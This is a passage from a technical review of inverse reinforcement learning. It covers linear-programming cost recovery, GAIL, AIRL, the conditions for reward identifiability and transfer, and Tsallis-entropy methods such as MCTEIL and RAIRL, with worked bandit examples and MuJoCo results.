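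$$g(x,a)=c(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(x')\mid x,a\big]-u(x)$$

is non-negative everywhere and averages to zero under the expert's occupancy measure. The function $u$ is then the optimal cost-to-go, and the slack is what an agent loses by taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards.

Without entropy, every expert is again optimal under any constant cost, because a constant cost makes the slack zero everywhere. The programme therefore requires the slack to integrate to 1 over the whole state-action space, and Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that this constraint excludes all constant costs. The constraint does not rule out potential shaping, since adding a shaping term to $c$ and the matching potential to $u$ leaves the slack unchanged.

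This method regularises the cost function. The analyst writes $c$ and $u$ as weighted sums of chosen basis functions and caps the sum of the absolute weights in each. The cap favours costs with few non-zero weights and keeps the programme linear. In the two-state example, an unregularised expert always moves to state 1 for any positive $\theta$. The demonstrations would then reveal only the sign of $\theta$, and the normalisation would set its size by convention. No cost that satisfies the normalisation would make an expert who moves there 71% of the time optimal. For such cases, the programme allows both conditions to fail by a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and minimises $\varepsilon$. A cost that meets the conditions with tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes the expert optimal to within $\varepsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is $101\,\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

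The slack must be non-negative at infinitely many state-action pairs, so the method checks it only at $N$ pairs drawn at random. Solving the resulting finite programme once gives the cost. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee ensures that, with a chosen probability, the recovered cost satisfies the conditions everywhere, up to a small extra tolerance. If the dynamics are unknown, the method also needs a simulator that can produce next states from any state-action pair.

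The number of demonstrations needed for an extra tolerance $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so the error shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. This is slower than the rate in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but the two are not directly comparable because the tolerance here measures how close to optimal the expert is under the recovered cost. The number of sampled pairs is the bigger problem, since it grows exponentially with the combined dimension of states and actions. Halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many pairs with one state variable and one action variable, and about two million times as many for a robot arm with seven joint angles, seven velocities and seven torques. Kamoutsi and colleagues recommend the method for small to medium-sized problems and suggest that drawing pairs from the expert's own occupancy measure might scale better.

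Their experiment used a small linear system with random disturbances and the cost $x^2+a^2$. The system had one state variable and one action, each between −10 and 10. The basis for the cost had nine polynomial terms, including both terms of the true cost, so the experiment did little to test the choice of basis. Over 1,000 independent runs, the recovered cost met the conditions more often as $N$ grew, and far fewer samples were enough than the theory requires. With unknown dynamics, the programme needed many more sampled pairs to reach the same reliability.

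## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with Shannon entropy

Exact dynamic programming needs known transition probabilities and a state space small enough to enumerate, neither of which is available for a walking robot. Adversarial methods use samples instead. The learner acts in the environment, a classifier compares its behaviour with the demonstrations, and the classifier's output becomes the reward for one small improvement of the policy.

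### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, allowed the reward to take any value at each state-action pair and controlled it with a reward regulariser $\psi$. They proved that learning such a reward and then optimising a policy for it gives, up to scale, the same policy as solving

$$\min_\pi\;\big\{\psi^*(d_E-d_\pi)-H(\pi)\big\},$$

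where $d_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure and $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. Each choice of $\psi$ therefore amounts to a way of measuring the distance between two occupancies. A constant $\psi$ forces an exact match, which is unworkable with few demonstrations because the learner could never visit a pair that the data happen to omit.

Their method, GAIL, requires positive rewards and sets $\psi$ to the average of $r-\ln(1-e^{-r})$ over the expert's state-action pairs. This penalty becomes very large when an expert pair earns almost nothing. Its conjugate is the best score a classifier can achieve at telling the two agents apart:

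$$\max_D\;\big\{\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[\ln D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\ln(1-D(s,a))]\big\}.$$

Here the discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels. GAIL alternates between a gradient step on $D$ and a policy step with reward $-\ln(1-D)$. The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy.

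GAIL worked with both discrete and continuous action spaces. On cartpole, which has two actions, one demonstration was enough for a perfect score of 200, against 72 for behavioural cloning. On a simulated humanoid with 17 continuous controls, 80 short demonstrations gave a score of 10,201, compared with 9,575 for the expert and 1,397 for cloning. Cloning did better on a reaching task with four demonstrations, scoring −11 against −67. GAIL also needs a lot of simulator data. The humanoid run used 75 million state-action pairs.

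But it does not produce a usable reward. For a fixed learner, the best discriminator is $d_E/(d_E+d_\pi)$. Once the learner matches the expert, this equals one half everywhere and every state-action pair receives a reward of $\ln 2$. A new entropy-regularised agent trained on that constant reward would act uniformly at random. An entropy bonus during training prevents an exact match and leaves a weak reward signal, but Ho and Ermon used one only on the reaching task. Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, occupancies depend on the transitions, so the reward still reflects the training dynamics when it is used in a new environment.

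### A discriminator that contains the policy

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the form of the classifier so that a reward would survive convergence. Their method, AIRL, uses

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a learned score and $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. Finn and colleagues had proposed the same form for whole trajectories in 2016. When Fu and colleagues implemented that version, which they called GAN-GCL, it learned poorly because its estimates had high variance.

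Each round of AIRL has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its trajectories.
2. Fit $f$ by logistic regression, with expert data as one class and the learner's data as the other.
3. Set the reward to $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The reward in step 3, averaged over the learner's behaviour, is the average of $f$ plus the Shannon entropy of the policy, so the regulariser comes from the form of the discriminator. Other entropies need a different term in place of $\ln\pi$. If $e^f=0.4$ for an action that the learner takes 10% of the time, then $D=0.8$ and the reward is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If the learner raises the probability to 40%, $D$ falls to 0.5 and the reward falls to zero.

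Equating this discriminator with the best one for a fixed learner gives the optimal score:

$$f(s,a)=\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)+\ln\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)},$$

where $d(s)$ is the frequency of state $s$. The second term favours states that the expert visits more often than the learner, and it vanishes once the two match. What remains is $\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the soft advantage. That is a compatible reward, but Kang notes that it contains only the expert's choice probabilities, which ordinary maximum likelihood also estimates.

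### Evaluating the policy's density

The discriminator needs $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the expert's actions as well as the learner's. With finitely many actions, the policy network gives each action a score $z_a$, and $\ln\pi(a\mid s)=z_a-\ln\sum_b e^{z_b}$. For continuous control, Fu and colleagues used a Gaussian policy. With mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in each action dimension,

$$\ln\pi(a\mid s)=-\sum_i\Big[\frac{(a_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\ln\sigma_i+0.919\Big].$$

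(The constant is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi)$.) A Gaussian is already normalised, so the intractable integral of $e^Q$ isn't needed. If the policy passes a Gaussian sample $u$ through tanh to keep torques within bounds, as soft actor-critic (SAC) does, $\ln\pi$ also needs the correction $-\sum_i\ln(1-\tanh^2u_i)$.

$f$ is harder to fit when actions are continuous. With finitely many actions, $\ln\pi$ never exceeds zero, but for a Gaussian policy over eight torques, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, it peaks at 11.1. $f$ must also reach 11.1 there for $D$ to equal one half. If one expert torque is five standard deviations from the learner's mean, $\ln\pi$ falls by 12.5, and $D$ is almost exactly 1 unless $f$ falls too.

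### Separating the reward from the shaping

To get more than the advantage, Fu and colleagues split the score into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The function $h$ is meant to absorb any potential shaping and leave the reward in $g$. This works in the earlier two-state example, where the expert earns 1 per step in state 1, with $\gamma=0.9$, and moves to state 1 with probability 0.711 from either state. At convergence the score must be $\ln 0.711=-0.341$ for moving to state 1 and $\ln 0.289=-1.241$ for moving to state 0. These scores differ by 0.9, which must equal $\gamma\,(h(1)-h(0))$, so $h(1)-h(0)=1$. The score for a given destination is the same from both starting states, so $g(1)-g(0)=h(1)-h(0)=1$, which is the true reward gap.

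If $g$ may depend on the action, then $g=\ln\pi_E$ with $h=0$ fits equally well, but the two rewards produce different behaviour when the dynamics change. Suppose each action now leads where the other used to. An agent trained on $g=\ln\pi_E$ still prefers the old action, so 71% of the time it goes to state 0. An agent trained on the state-only reward goes 71% of the time to state 1, as the expert would.

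### What the recovery theorem requires

Fu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ the soft value, each up to a constant. Kang lists four conditions and shows that the ambiguity can return if any of them fails.

The true reward and $g$ must both depend only on the state. This rules out effort penalties, such as the one on torque in the standard ant benchmark.

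The transitions must be deterministic. Suppose each move in the two-state example succeeds only 80% of the time. The target $\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)$ does not depend on the next state, but $h(s')$ does. The score can therefore match the target for both next states only if $h(0)=h(1)$, but then the score is the same for every action. Fu and colleagues treat the score here as a one-sample estimate of the advantage. Their derivation also starts from the trajectory formula that made the agent in Ziebart's shortcut example seek risk.

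*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) handles random transitions by learning a transition model and using it to shape the reward. Kang accepts that replacing $h(s')$ with its expected value removes the mismatch, up to errors in the model, but finds that this does not guarantee a unique reward. Suppose three states have potentials of 0, 1 and 2. One action leads to the middle state, and another leads to either of the other two with equal probability. The expected potential is 1 under both actions, so we cannot infer the potentials from choices between these actions.

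Fu and colleagues also require decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of these links must connect all states. A chessboard on which an agent must move one square horizontally or vertically at every step violates this condition. The agent alternates between black and white squares regardless of its actions, so a reward bonus on every black square doesn't affect its choices. If a new environment lets the agent stand still, the same bonus rewards it for waiting on black squares.

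Finally, training must reach the exact solution. A Gaussian learner cannot reach it if the expert alternates between two quite different torques in the same state.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider decomposability too restrictive and propose a test on the matrix $P$ of state-to-state transitions under the expert's policy. They argue that, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the reward is recoverable exactly when $P-I$ has rank one less than the number of states. They show that large random matrices pass this test with high probability. The chessboard also passes, because the token can get from any square to any other, but its reward is still ambiguous. The proof solves for potentials that leave the reward unchanged and omits those that change it without changing behaviour. The random matrices are also a poor model of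 a maze, because in them almost every state can lead to every other in one step.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random MDPs with 16 states and four actions. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on that reward was optimal under a new transition matrix. When AIRL learned a state-action reward instead, an agent trained on that reward did only slightly better than chance under the new transition matrix.

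Two continuous-control tests followed. In one, a point mass had to reach a goal in a maze, and the wall moved between training and testing, blocking the old route. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and its two front legs were shrunk and disabled for testing. In each case, a new agent trained on the learned reward in the changed environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports mean scores over five runs, where higher is better.

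| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, reused unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, it was the only learned reward that produced forward movement (the ant crawled on its hind legs), but the score was 41% of that achieved with the true reward. The GAN-GCL results are weak evidence about transfer because that method had already failed on the original tasks. AIRL's reward term was linear in these experiments, which probably helped with a goal as simple as running forwards.

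Restricting the reward to states lowers performance in ordinary imitation. Given 50 demonstrations of a running "half-cheetah", AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one. GAIL scored 1,643 and the expert 1,811.

Several later studies found that AIRL rewards transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement-learning algorithm used inside AIRL. They repeated the maze and ant tests and added harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only fresh data from the current policy, transferred well when SAC trained the new agent, and results were close to those for the true reward in all five tests. Rewards learned with SAC, which reuses old data, transferred badly. They argue that reweighting old data adds variance, but standard SAC does not reweight it, so the cause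 remains unclear. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report the same trade-off, with SAC making imitation much more efficient but harming reward recovery.

### Why alternating updates can be unstable

A case with one state and two actions shows how alternation can go wrong. The expert chooses each action half the time. Let $x$ be the learned reward gap between the first action and the second, and $y$ the learner's log-odds of choosing the first. Close to the solution $x=y=0$, a feature-matching reward step of size $\alpha$ and then a policy-gradient step of size $\beta$ give

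$$x\leftarrow x-\tfrac{\alpha}{4}\,y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,(x-\lambda y).$$

Without entropy ($\lambda=0$), small steps make the reward and policy circle the solution indefinitely. When the policy overuses an action, the reward for that action keeps falling until the overuse stops, and by then it has fallen too far. A positive $\lambda$ damps this cycle, so small steps converge. A discriminator's logistic loss also adds some damping.

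Neural networks trained on samples cause further problems. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) froze the policy in AMP, an adversarial method for imitating motion, and kept training the discriminator. The rewards varied widely although the behaviour had not changed. If the discriminator perfectly separates the expert from the learner, a reward of $\ln D$ tends to minus infinity for everything the learner does and no longer shows which actions are better.

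Discriminator scores that are too high also do harm. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), an overconfident discriminator can give poor transitions scores near 1 early in training. Under GAIL's formula, raising $D$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles the reward from 4.6 to 9.2.

Forgetting may be the more serious fault for reward recovery. Fu and colleagues observed that the final reward fits the latest policy's behaviour and can lose the information that guided earlier policies. An agent retrained from scratch passes through those early stages again, so the reward can fail to train it even when imitation succeeded. They partly remedied this by training the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds.

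*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar buffers, takes several discriminator steps per policy step, and caps the size of rewards. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) instead searches for a better formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. These measures can bring training closer to the exact solution, but they do not address action-dependent rewards or random transitions.

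Other recent work changes AIRL more substantially. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) found that AIRL struggled to infer an informative reward in two-player limit hold'em poker, where cards are hidden and chance matters. The paper added a supervised loss on the expert's actions and random regularisation, which made learning faster and steadier. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) drops the alternation and recovers the reward once, at the end. In point-mass mazes and a simulated kitchen, agents trained on that reward had the best or nearly the best final scores in most settings.

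## Regularised adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with other entropies

The term $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ in AIRL's discriminator ties the method to Shannon entropy. Jeon and colleagues replaced it with an expression that works for any strongly convex policy regulariser whose gradient can be computed, and called the result regularised adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (RAIRL).

The main reason to use another entropy is that a softmax agent gives every action a positive probability. Suppose one action is worth 5 and a hundred others are worth 0. The softmax agent takes the good action only 60% of the time, whereas the sparsemax agent always takes it. An analyst who assumes softmax behaviour and sees the good action 99% of the time has to infer that it is worth 9.2 more than the others. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists giving bad actions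 zero probability and steadier training among the reported benefits of Tsallis entropy in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Tsallis entropy in imitation learning

Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, took the feature-matching problem behind maximum causal entropy IRL and replaced the Shannon entropy with

$$W(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\big[1-\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

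In each state, this is the $q=2$ regulariser from the worked example in the first section, with its sign reversed. They proved that $W$ is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so the matching problem has exactly one solution, and that this solution is a sparsemax policy.

Their argument for $W$ parallels the one for Shannon entropy, where the solution minimises the worst-case log loss. The Tsallis solution minimises the worst-case Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the action that occurred. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so a predictor can give some actions zero probability without risking an infinite loss, as it would under log loss.

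The MCTEIL algorithm is GAIL with $W$ as its entropy bonus. It uses GAIL's discriminator, which becomes uninformative as the learner's behaviour approaches the expert's, so MCTEIL produces a policy but not a reward function that remains useful after training.

For continuous actions, Lee and colleagues used a mixture of $K$ Gaussians and set the mixture weights $w_i$ by sparsemax, so that the number of active components can vary from state to state. A mixture has no closed-form Shannon entropy. Its Tsallis entropy at $q=2$ needs only the integral of the squared density, which is

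$$\int\pi(a\mid s)^2\,da=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_iw_j\,\mathcal N(\mu_i;\,\mu_j,\,\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j).$$

For two equally weighted components with the same covariance, the integral is half as large when they are far apart as when they coincide, so the entropy bonus pushes their means apart. Estimating $W$ from the densities of sampled actions, without the formula, worked poorly.

Lee and colleagues tested MCTEIL on a point mass with four goals and four regions to avoid, using 300 demonstrations. By the end of training, MCTEIL had learned to reach all the demonstrated goals. A version of GAIL with the same number of mixture components, weighted by softmax, earned a similar return, but the means of its components collapsed onto a few of the goals. They also tested both methods on four simulated robots with 4 to 25 demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations increased, MCTEIL had the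 highest returns on three robots and roughly tied with the softmax mixture on the fourth, Walker2d. Each result comes from three runs, and they chose the number of components by brute-force search.

### A reward built from the regulariser and its gradient

Geist and colleagues had already given a formula for a compatible reward. Find action values $Q_E$ for which the expert's policy is optimal, then run Bellman's recursion backwards:

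$$r_E(s,a)=Q_E(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\Omega^*(Q_E(s',\cdot))\big].$$

This requires the transition probabilities and a way to recover $Q_E$ from the policy. Jeon and colleagues removed both requirements. Potential shaping with $\Phi(s)=\Omega^*(Q_E(s,\cdot))$ cancels the next-state term and leaves $Q_E(s,a)-\Omega^*(Q_E(s,\cdot))$, which doesn't involve the transition probabilities.

For $Q_E$ they chose the gradient $\nabla\Omega(\pi_E)$. To see that this works, write out the agent's problem in one state with those action values. Maximising $\langle p,\nabla\Omega(\pi_E)\rangle-\Omega(p)$ over distributions $p$ is the same as minimising $D_\Omega(p\,\|\,\pi_E)$, because the two differ only in sign and in terms that do not involve $p$. The minimum is at $p=\pi_E$. Substituting $\pi_E$ gives the value of the conjugate, and the reward becomes

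$$t(s,a;\pi_E)=[\nabla\Omega(\pi_E)](a)-\langle\pi_E,\nabla\Omega(\pi_E)\rangle+\Omega(\pi_E),$$

where $\pi_E$ stands for the expert's action distribution in state $s$. In a conference talk, Jeon and colleagues describe $t$ as the expert's advantage function in the regularised MDP.

Now let an agent with some other policy $\pi$ collect this reward. In one state, its average reward minus its penalty is

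$$\langle\nabla\Omega(\pi_E),\,\pi-\pi_E\rangle+\Omega(\pi_E)-\Omega(\pi)=-D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E).$$

Summing over time gives

$$J_\Omega(t,\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,D_\Omega\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_i)\big)\Big].$$

Maximising the reward therefore minimises a discounted sum of Bregman divergences to the expert, over the states that the learner visits. The expert scores zero, and a learner that differs from the expert in any state it visits scores less. This holds for every transition function, because $t$ does not contain the transition function.

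*On the connection between Bregman divergence and value* (2022) relates the same divergence to lost value for any reward in a regularised MDP, provided that the optimal policy gives every action positive probability. When the expert's policy meets this condition, an imperfect imitator therefore loses the same amount of value under $t$ as under any other compatible reward.

$t$ is also the gradient of the average regulariser with respect to the expert's occupancy measure. If the average regulariser is strictly convex in the occupancy measure, the agent minimises a Bregman divergence between whole occupancies. A regulariser that is strictly convex in each state does not guarantee that its average is strictly convex in the occupancy measure. Jeon and colleagues cite Ho and Ermon's proof for Shannon entropy and Lee and colleagues' for Tsallis entropy at $q=2$.

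### The four-armed bandit

A bandit has one state, so the rewards can be worked out by hand. Jeon and colleagues consider regularisers of the form $\Omega(p)=-\lambda\sum_a p(a)\,\phi(p(a))$. Shannon entropy has $\phi(x)=-\ln x$. Tsallis entropy has $\phi(x)=\frac{k}{q-1}(1-x^{q-1})$, where $k$ is a scale. They also tested $\phi(x)=e-e^x$, $\cos(\pi x/2)$ and $1-\sin(\pi x/2)$. (With three or more actions, the sine version is not convex near deterministic policies, so the uniqueness theorem does not cover it.)

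With $q=2$, $k=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the regulariser is $\sum_a p(a)^2-1$, twice the one that Lee and colleagues used. Its gradient is $2p(a)$, and the reward is

$$t(a)=2\pi_E(a)-\sum_b\pi_E(b)^2-1.$$

If an expert plays the arms with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the squared probabilities sum to 0.3, so $t(a)=2\pi_E(a)-1.3$. For Shannon entropy, the general formula reduces to $t(a)=\ln\pi_E(a)$. The same calculations for a sparse expert, who never plays the first two arms, give the lower half of the table.

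| Expert's probability | Shannon reward | Tsallis reward, q = 2 | Exponential reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.1 | −1.92 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.9 | −1.67 |
| 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.7 | −1.38 |
| 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.5 | −1.05 |
| 0 (sparse expert, two arms) | −∞ | −1.56 | −2.74 |
| 1/3 | −1.10 | −0.89 | −1.88 |
| 2/3 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.49 |

The dense expert's average Tsallis reward is −0.7, which equals its penalty of $0.3-1$, so its regularised return is zero. An agent that plays the arms uniformly has an average reward of −0.8 and a penalty of −0.75. Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives a regularised return of −0.05. This is the negative of the squared distance between the two policies, because squared distance is the Bregman divergence of this regulariser.

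With Shannon entropy, reproducing the sparse expert's behaviour requires a reward of −∞ on the unused arms. With Tsallis entropy, a reward of −1.56 is enough, and any lower reward would produce the same behaviour. The formula therefore gives the highest reward at which the agent still never chooses those arms.

### How RAIRL learns the reward from samples

The formula for $t$ needs the expert's probabilities, and the analyst has only demonstrations. RAIRL gets round this with a discriminator that contains the $t$ of the learner's own policy, which is known:

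$$D(s,a)=\sigma\big(r(s,a)-t(s,a;\pi)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward being learned and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With Shannon entropy and $\lambda=1$, $t$ is $\ln\pi$ and the discriminator is the same as AIRL's. Training proceeds as in AIRL, except that the policy step maximises $r$ minus the chosen regulariser.

For the policy step, Jeon and colleagues used regularised actor-critic, an algorithm that Yang, Li and Zhang published in 2019. It replaces the $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ term in soft actor-critic with $\lambda\phi(\pi(a\mid s))$.

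As in AIRL, the optimal reward for a fixed learner includes a log-ratio of occupancies and reduces to $t(s,a;\pi_E)$ once the learner matches the expert:

$$\hat r(s,a)=t(s,a;\pi)+\ln\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)}.$$

Jeon and colleagues write the policy step as minimising two penalties, the Bregman divergence from the old policy and the KL divergence from the expert's occupancy. This is correct only for small steps, because the learned reward contains the old policy's occupancy and their equation replaces it with the new policy's.

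In the bandit, a large step can make the learner drop an arm that the expert plays. If the learner starts from a uniform policy, with the dense expert, $q=2$ and $\lambda=1$, the optimal rewards are −1.67, −0.97, −0.57 and −0.28. An agent that optimised these rewards completely would play the arms with probabilities 0, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. The expert plays the first arm 10% of the time, so the log-ratio for that arm would then be infinite. With $\lambda=5$, the value in their bandit experiment, the same step leads to 0.17, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.31, and repeating it converges to the expert. The coefficient $\lambda$ thus also limits how far the policy moves in each round. The actual algorithm takes gradient steps instead of optimising completely, which limits the movement further.

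### Two ways to represent the reward

Jeon and colleagues compared two models of $r$. The non-structured model is an ordinary neural network that outputs one number for a state and action. The density-based model uses the known form of $t$:

$$r(s,a)=-f'_\phi\big(\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\big)+B(s),\qquad f_\phi(x)=x\,\phi(x).$$

The network for $\tilde\pi$ is separate from the learner's policy. It outputs a probability distribution, using a softmax layer for discrete actions or a Gaussian for continuous ones. A second network outputs $B(s)$. For Tsallis entropy with $q=2$, the first term is $2\tilde\pi(a\mid s)-1$.

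The two models differ where there are no data. Late in training, neither the sparse expert nor a good imitator plays the first two arms, so the classifier receives no examples of them and nothing corrects an unstructured network's output for them. In the density-based model, raising $\tilde\pi$ to one third and two thirds on the other arms leaves no probability for the first two, and the formula then determines their rewards.

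Jeon and colleagues tested this with 1,000 samples from the expert and five runs per setting. Both models recovered the correct rewards for the dense expert under all the regularisers. For the sparse expert, only the density-based model recovered the rewards of the unused arms. They conclude that this model is needed to recover rewards correctly, since demonstrations usually cover few actions. But "correct" here means equal to $t$, which is only one of the rewards that fit the sparse expert.

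### Closed forms for Gaussian policies

The derivation of $t$ also holds for continuous actions, but the action-independent part of $t$ then contains an integral over all actions, which usually has no closed form. It does have one if the regulariser is a Tsallis entropy and the policy is a Gaussian with independent components. For $d$ action dimensions with standard deviations $\sigma_i$,

$$\int\pi(a\mid s)^q\,da=q^{-d/2}\prod_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_i\big)^{1-q},$$

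where the $\pi$ under the root is the number. With $k=\lambda=1$, the reward simplifies to

$$t(s,a;\pi)=\frac{q\,\pi(a\mid s)^{q-1}-1}{q-1}-\int\pi(b\mid s)^q\,db.$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this tends to $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. The Bregman divergence between two Gaussians $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ is

$$D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{q-1}\int\pi^q+\int\hat\pi^q-\frac{q}{q-1}\int\pi\,\hat\pi^{\,q-1}.$$

All three integrals have closed forms. At $q=2$ the last one is the product over dimensions of normal densities $\mathcal N(\mu_i;\hat\mu_i,\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_i^2)$, and the divergence is the integral of $(\pi-\hat\pi)^2$.

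### What the Gaussian restriction costs

The optimal policy under a Tsallis regulariser is usually not Gaussian. If the action value is $-a^2/2$, the Shannon-optimal policy is a standard normal distribution. With the regulariser $\int p^2-1$, the optimal density is $(c^2-a^2)/4$ between $-c$ and $c$, with $c\approx1.44$, and zero outside. *Continuous-time q-learning in jump-diffusion models under Tsallis entropy* (Bo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also found optimal policies confined to a bounded range of actions in two control problems, one of them the sale of a large shareholding in a dark pool.

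A Gaussian policy cannot exclude actions, although the ability to do so was the reason for choosing Tsallis entropy. A Gaussian expert is still exactly optimal for its own reward $t$, but at $q=2$ that reward is a Gaussian function of the action plus a constant, which is an unlikely shape for a real preference about torques.

A Gaussian also has only one peak. At $q=2$ a mixture can be used instead, because $t$ depends only on the density and the integral of its square, and Lee and colleagues' formula gives that integral for mixtures.

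### How the reward scales with the number of torques

The squared density of a one-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of $e^{-3}$, about 0.05, integrates to 5.67. For eight independent torques with the same standard deviation, the result is the eighth power of that integral, about 1.06 million. The formulas above give the implied rewards for an expert with these eight torques when $k=\lambda=1$.

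| q | Reward at the expert's mean | One standard deviation off in every torque | Far from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shannon) | 16.6 | 12.6 | falls without limit |
| 1.5 | 11,551 | 857 | −816 |
| 2 | 32.9 million | −0.44 million | −1.06 million |

Small changes in the policy's standard deviations matter as much as its mean. Jeon and colleagues let each standard deviation range from 0.01 to 2, so the integral for eight torques can vary by a factor of $200^8$, or about $2.6\times10^{18}$.

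The last column matters for an agent that starts from scratch, because at $q=2$ the reward is almost constant except in a small region around the expert's mean. An agent that begins with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the right torques, has an 8% chance of landing within two of the expert's standard deviations on any one torque, and about a two-in-a-billion chance of doing so on all eight at once.

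Jeon and colleagues plotted the divergence from an expert of this width in one dimension and found that the low-divergence region shrinks as $q$ rises from 1 to 2. They infer that a larger $q$ requires a tighter match of means and variances. The closed form supports this when the learner is close to the expert. For a learner of the same width whose mean is off by 0.1, the divergence is 7.2 at $q=2$ and 2.0 for KL. But as the error grows from 0.3 to 1, the Tsallis divergence at $q=2$ stays at 11.3, while KL rises from 18 to 202. A learner that starts far away therefore gets almost no indication at $q=2$ of which way to move.

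### Bermuda World: retraining with eight actions

Bermuda World is a plane on which the agent starts at a random point on a line and moves in one of eight directions. The expert heads for one of three targets ten units above the line and chooses each with probability inversely proportional to the fourth power of its distance. From the middle of the line, the expert goes straight up 44% of the time and diagonally to each side 28% of the time. It never uses the other five directions.

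Jeon and colleagues trained RAIRL on 1,000 demonstrations and measured the mean Bregman divergence of the learner's policy from the expert's in the states the learner visited. The learner imitated the expert about equally well with both reward models.

They then ran a retraining test, discarding the policy and training randomly initialised agents on the learned reward. The agents came closer to the expert with the density-based reward than with the non-structured one, a difference that did not appear in the imitation results. They tried $\lambda$ values of 1, 5 and 10, and 5 and 10 gave better rewards than 1.

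RAIRL's lowest divergences were comparable to behavioural cloning's. Jeon and colleagues suggest that with so many demonstrations, cloning may already be near the limit of what the policy network can represent. The new agents trained in the original environment, so the result shows that the reward is reusable there, but it gives no evidence of an advantage over cloning.

### Continuous control: good imitation, failed retraining

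The continuous-action experiments used four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, 100 demonstrations from a Gaussian expert, and Tsallis entropy with $q$ equal to 1, 1.5 and 2. Jeon and colleagues moved the tanh squashing from the policy into the environment to keep policies Gaussian while limiting the torques.

On Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, RAIRL reached the expert's score with every $q$ and both reward models. On Ant, it still fell short of the expert after two million steps. The non-structured model did much better there than the density-based one, the reverse of the result with discrete actions. The density-based model's reward depends on a Gaussian density over eight torques, so the scaling problem may be why it did worse.

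Learners with equal scores still differed greatly in behaviour. Jeon and colleagues measured each learner's divergence from the expert with $q'$ equal to 1, 1.5 and 2. Training with $q=2$ gave the lowest divergence in most cases on all three measures. Shannon entropy usually gave the highest, even on the KL divergence ($q'=1$), which the Shannon version is meant to minimise. They attribute this to the tighter matching at larger $q$.

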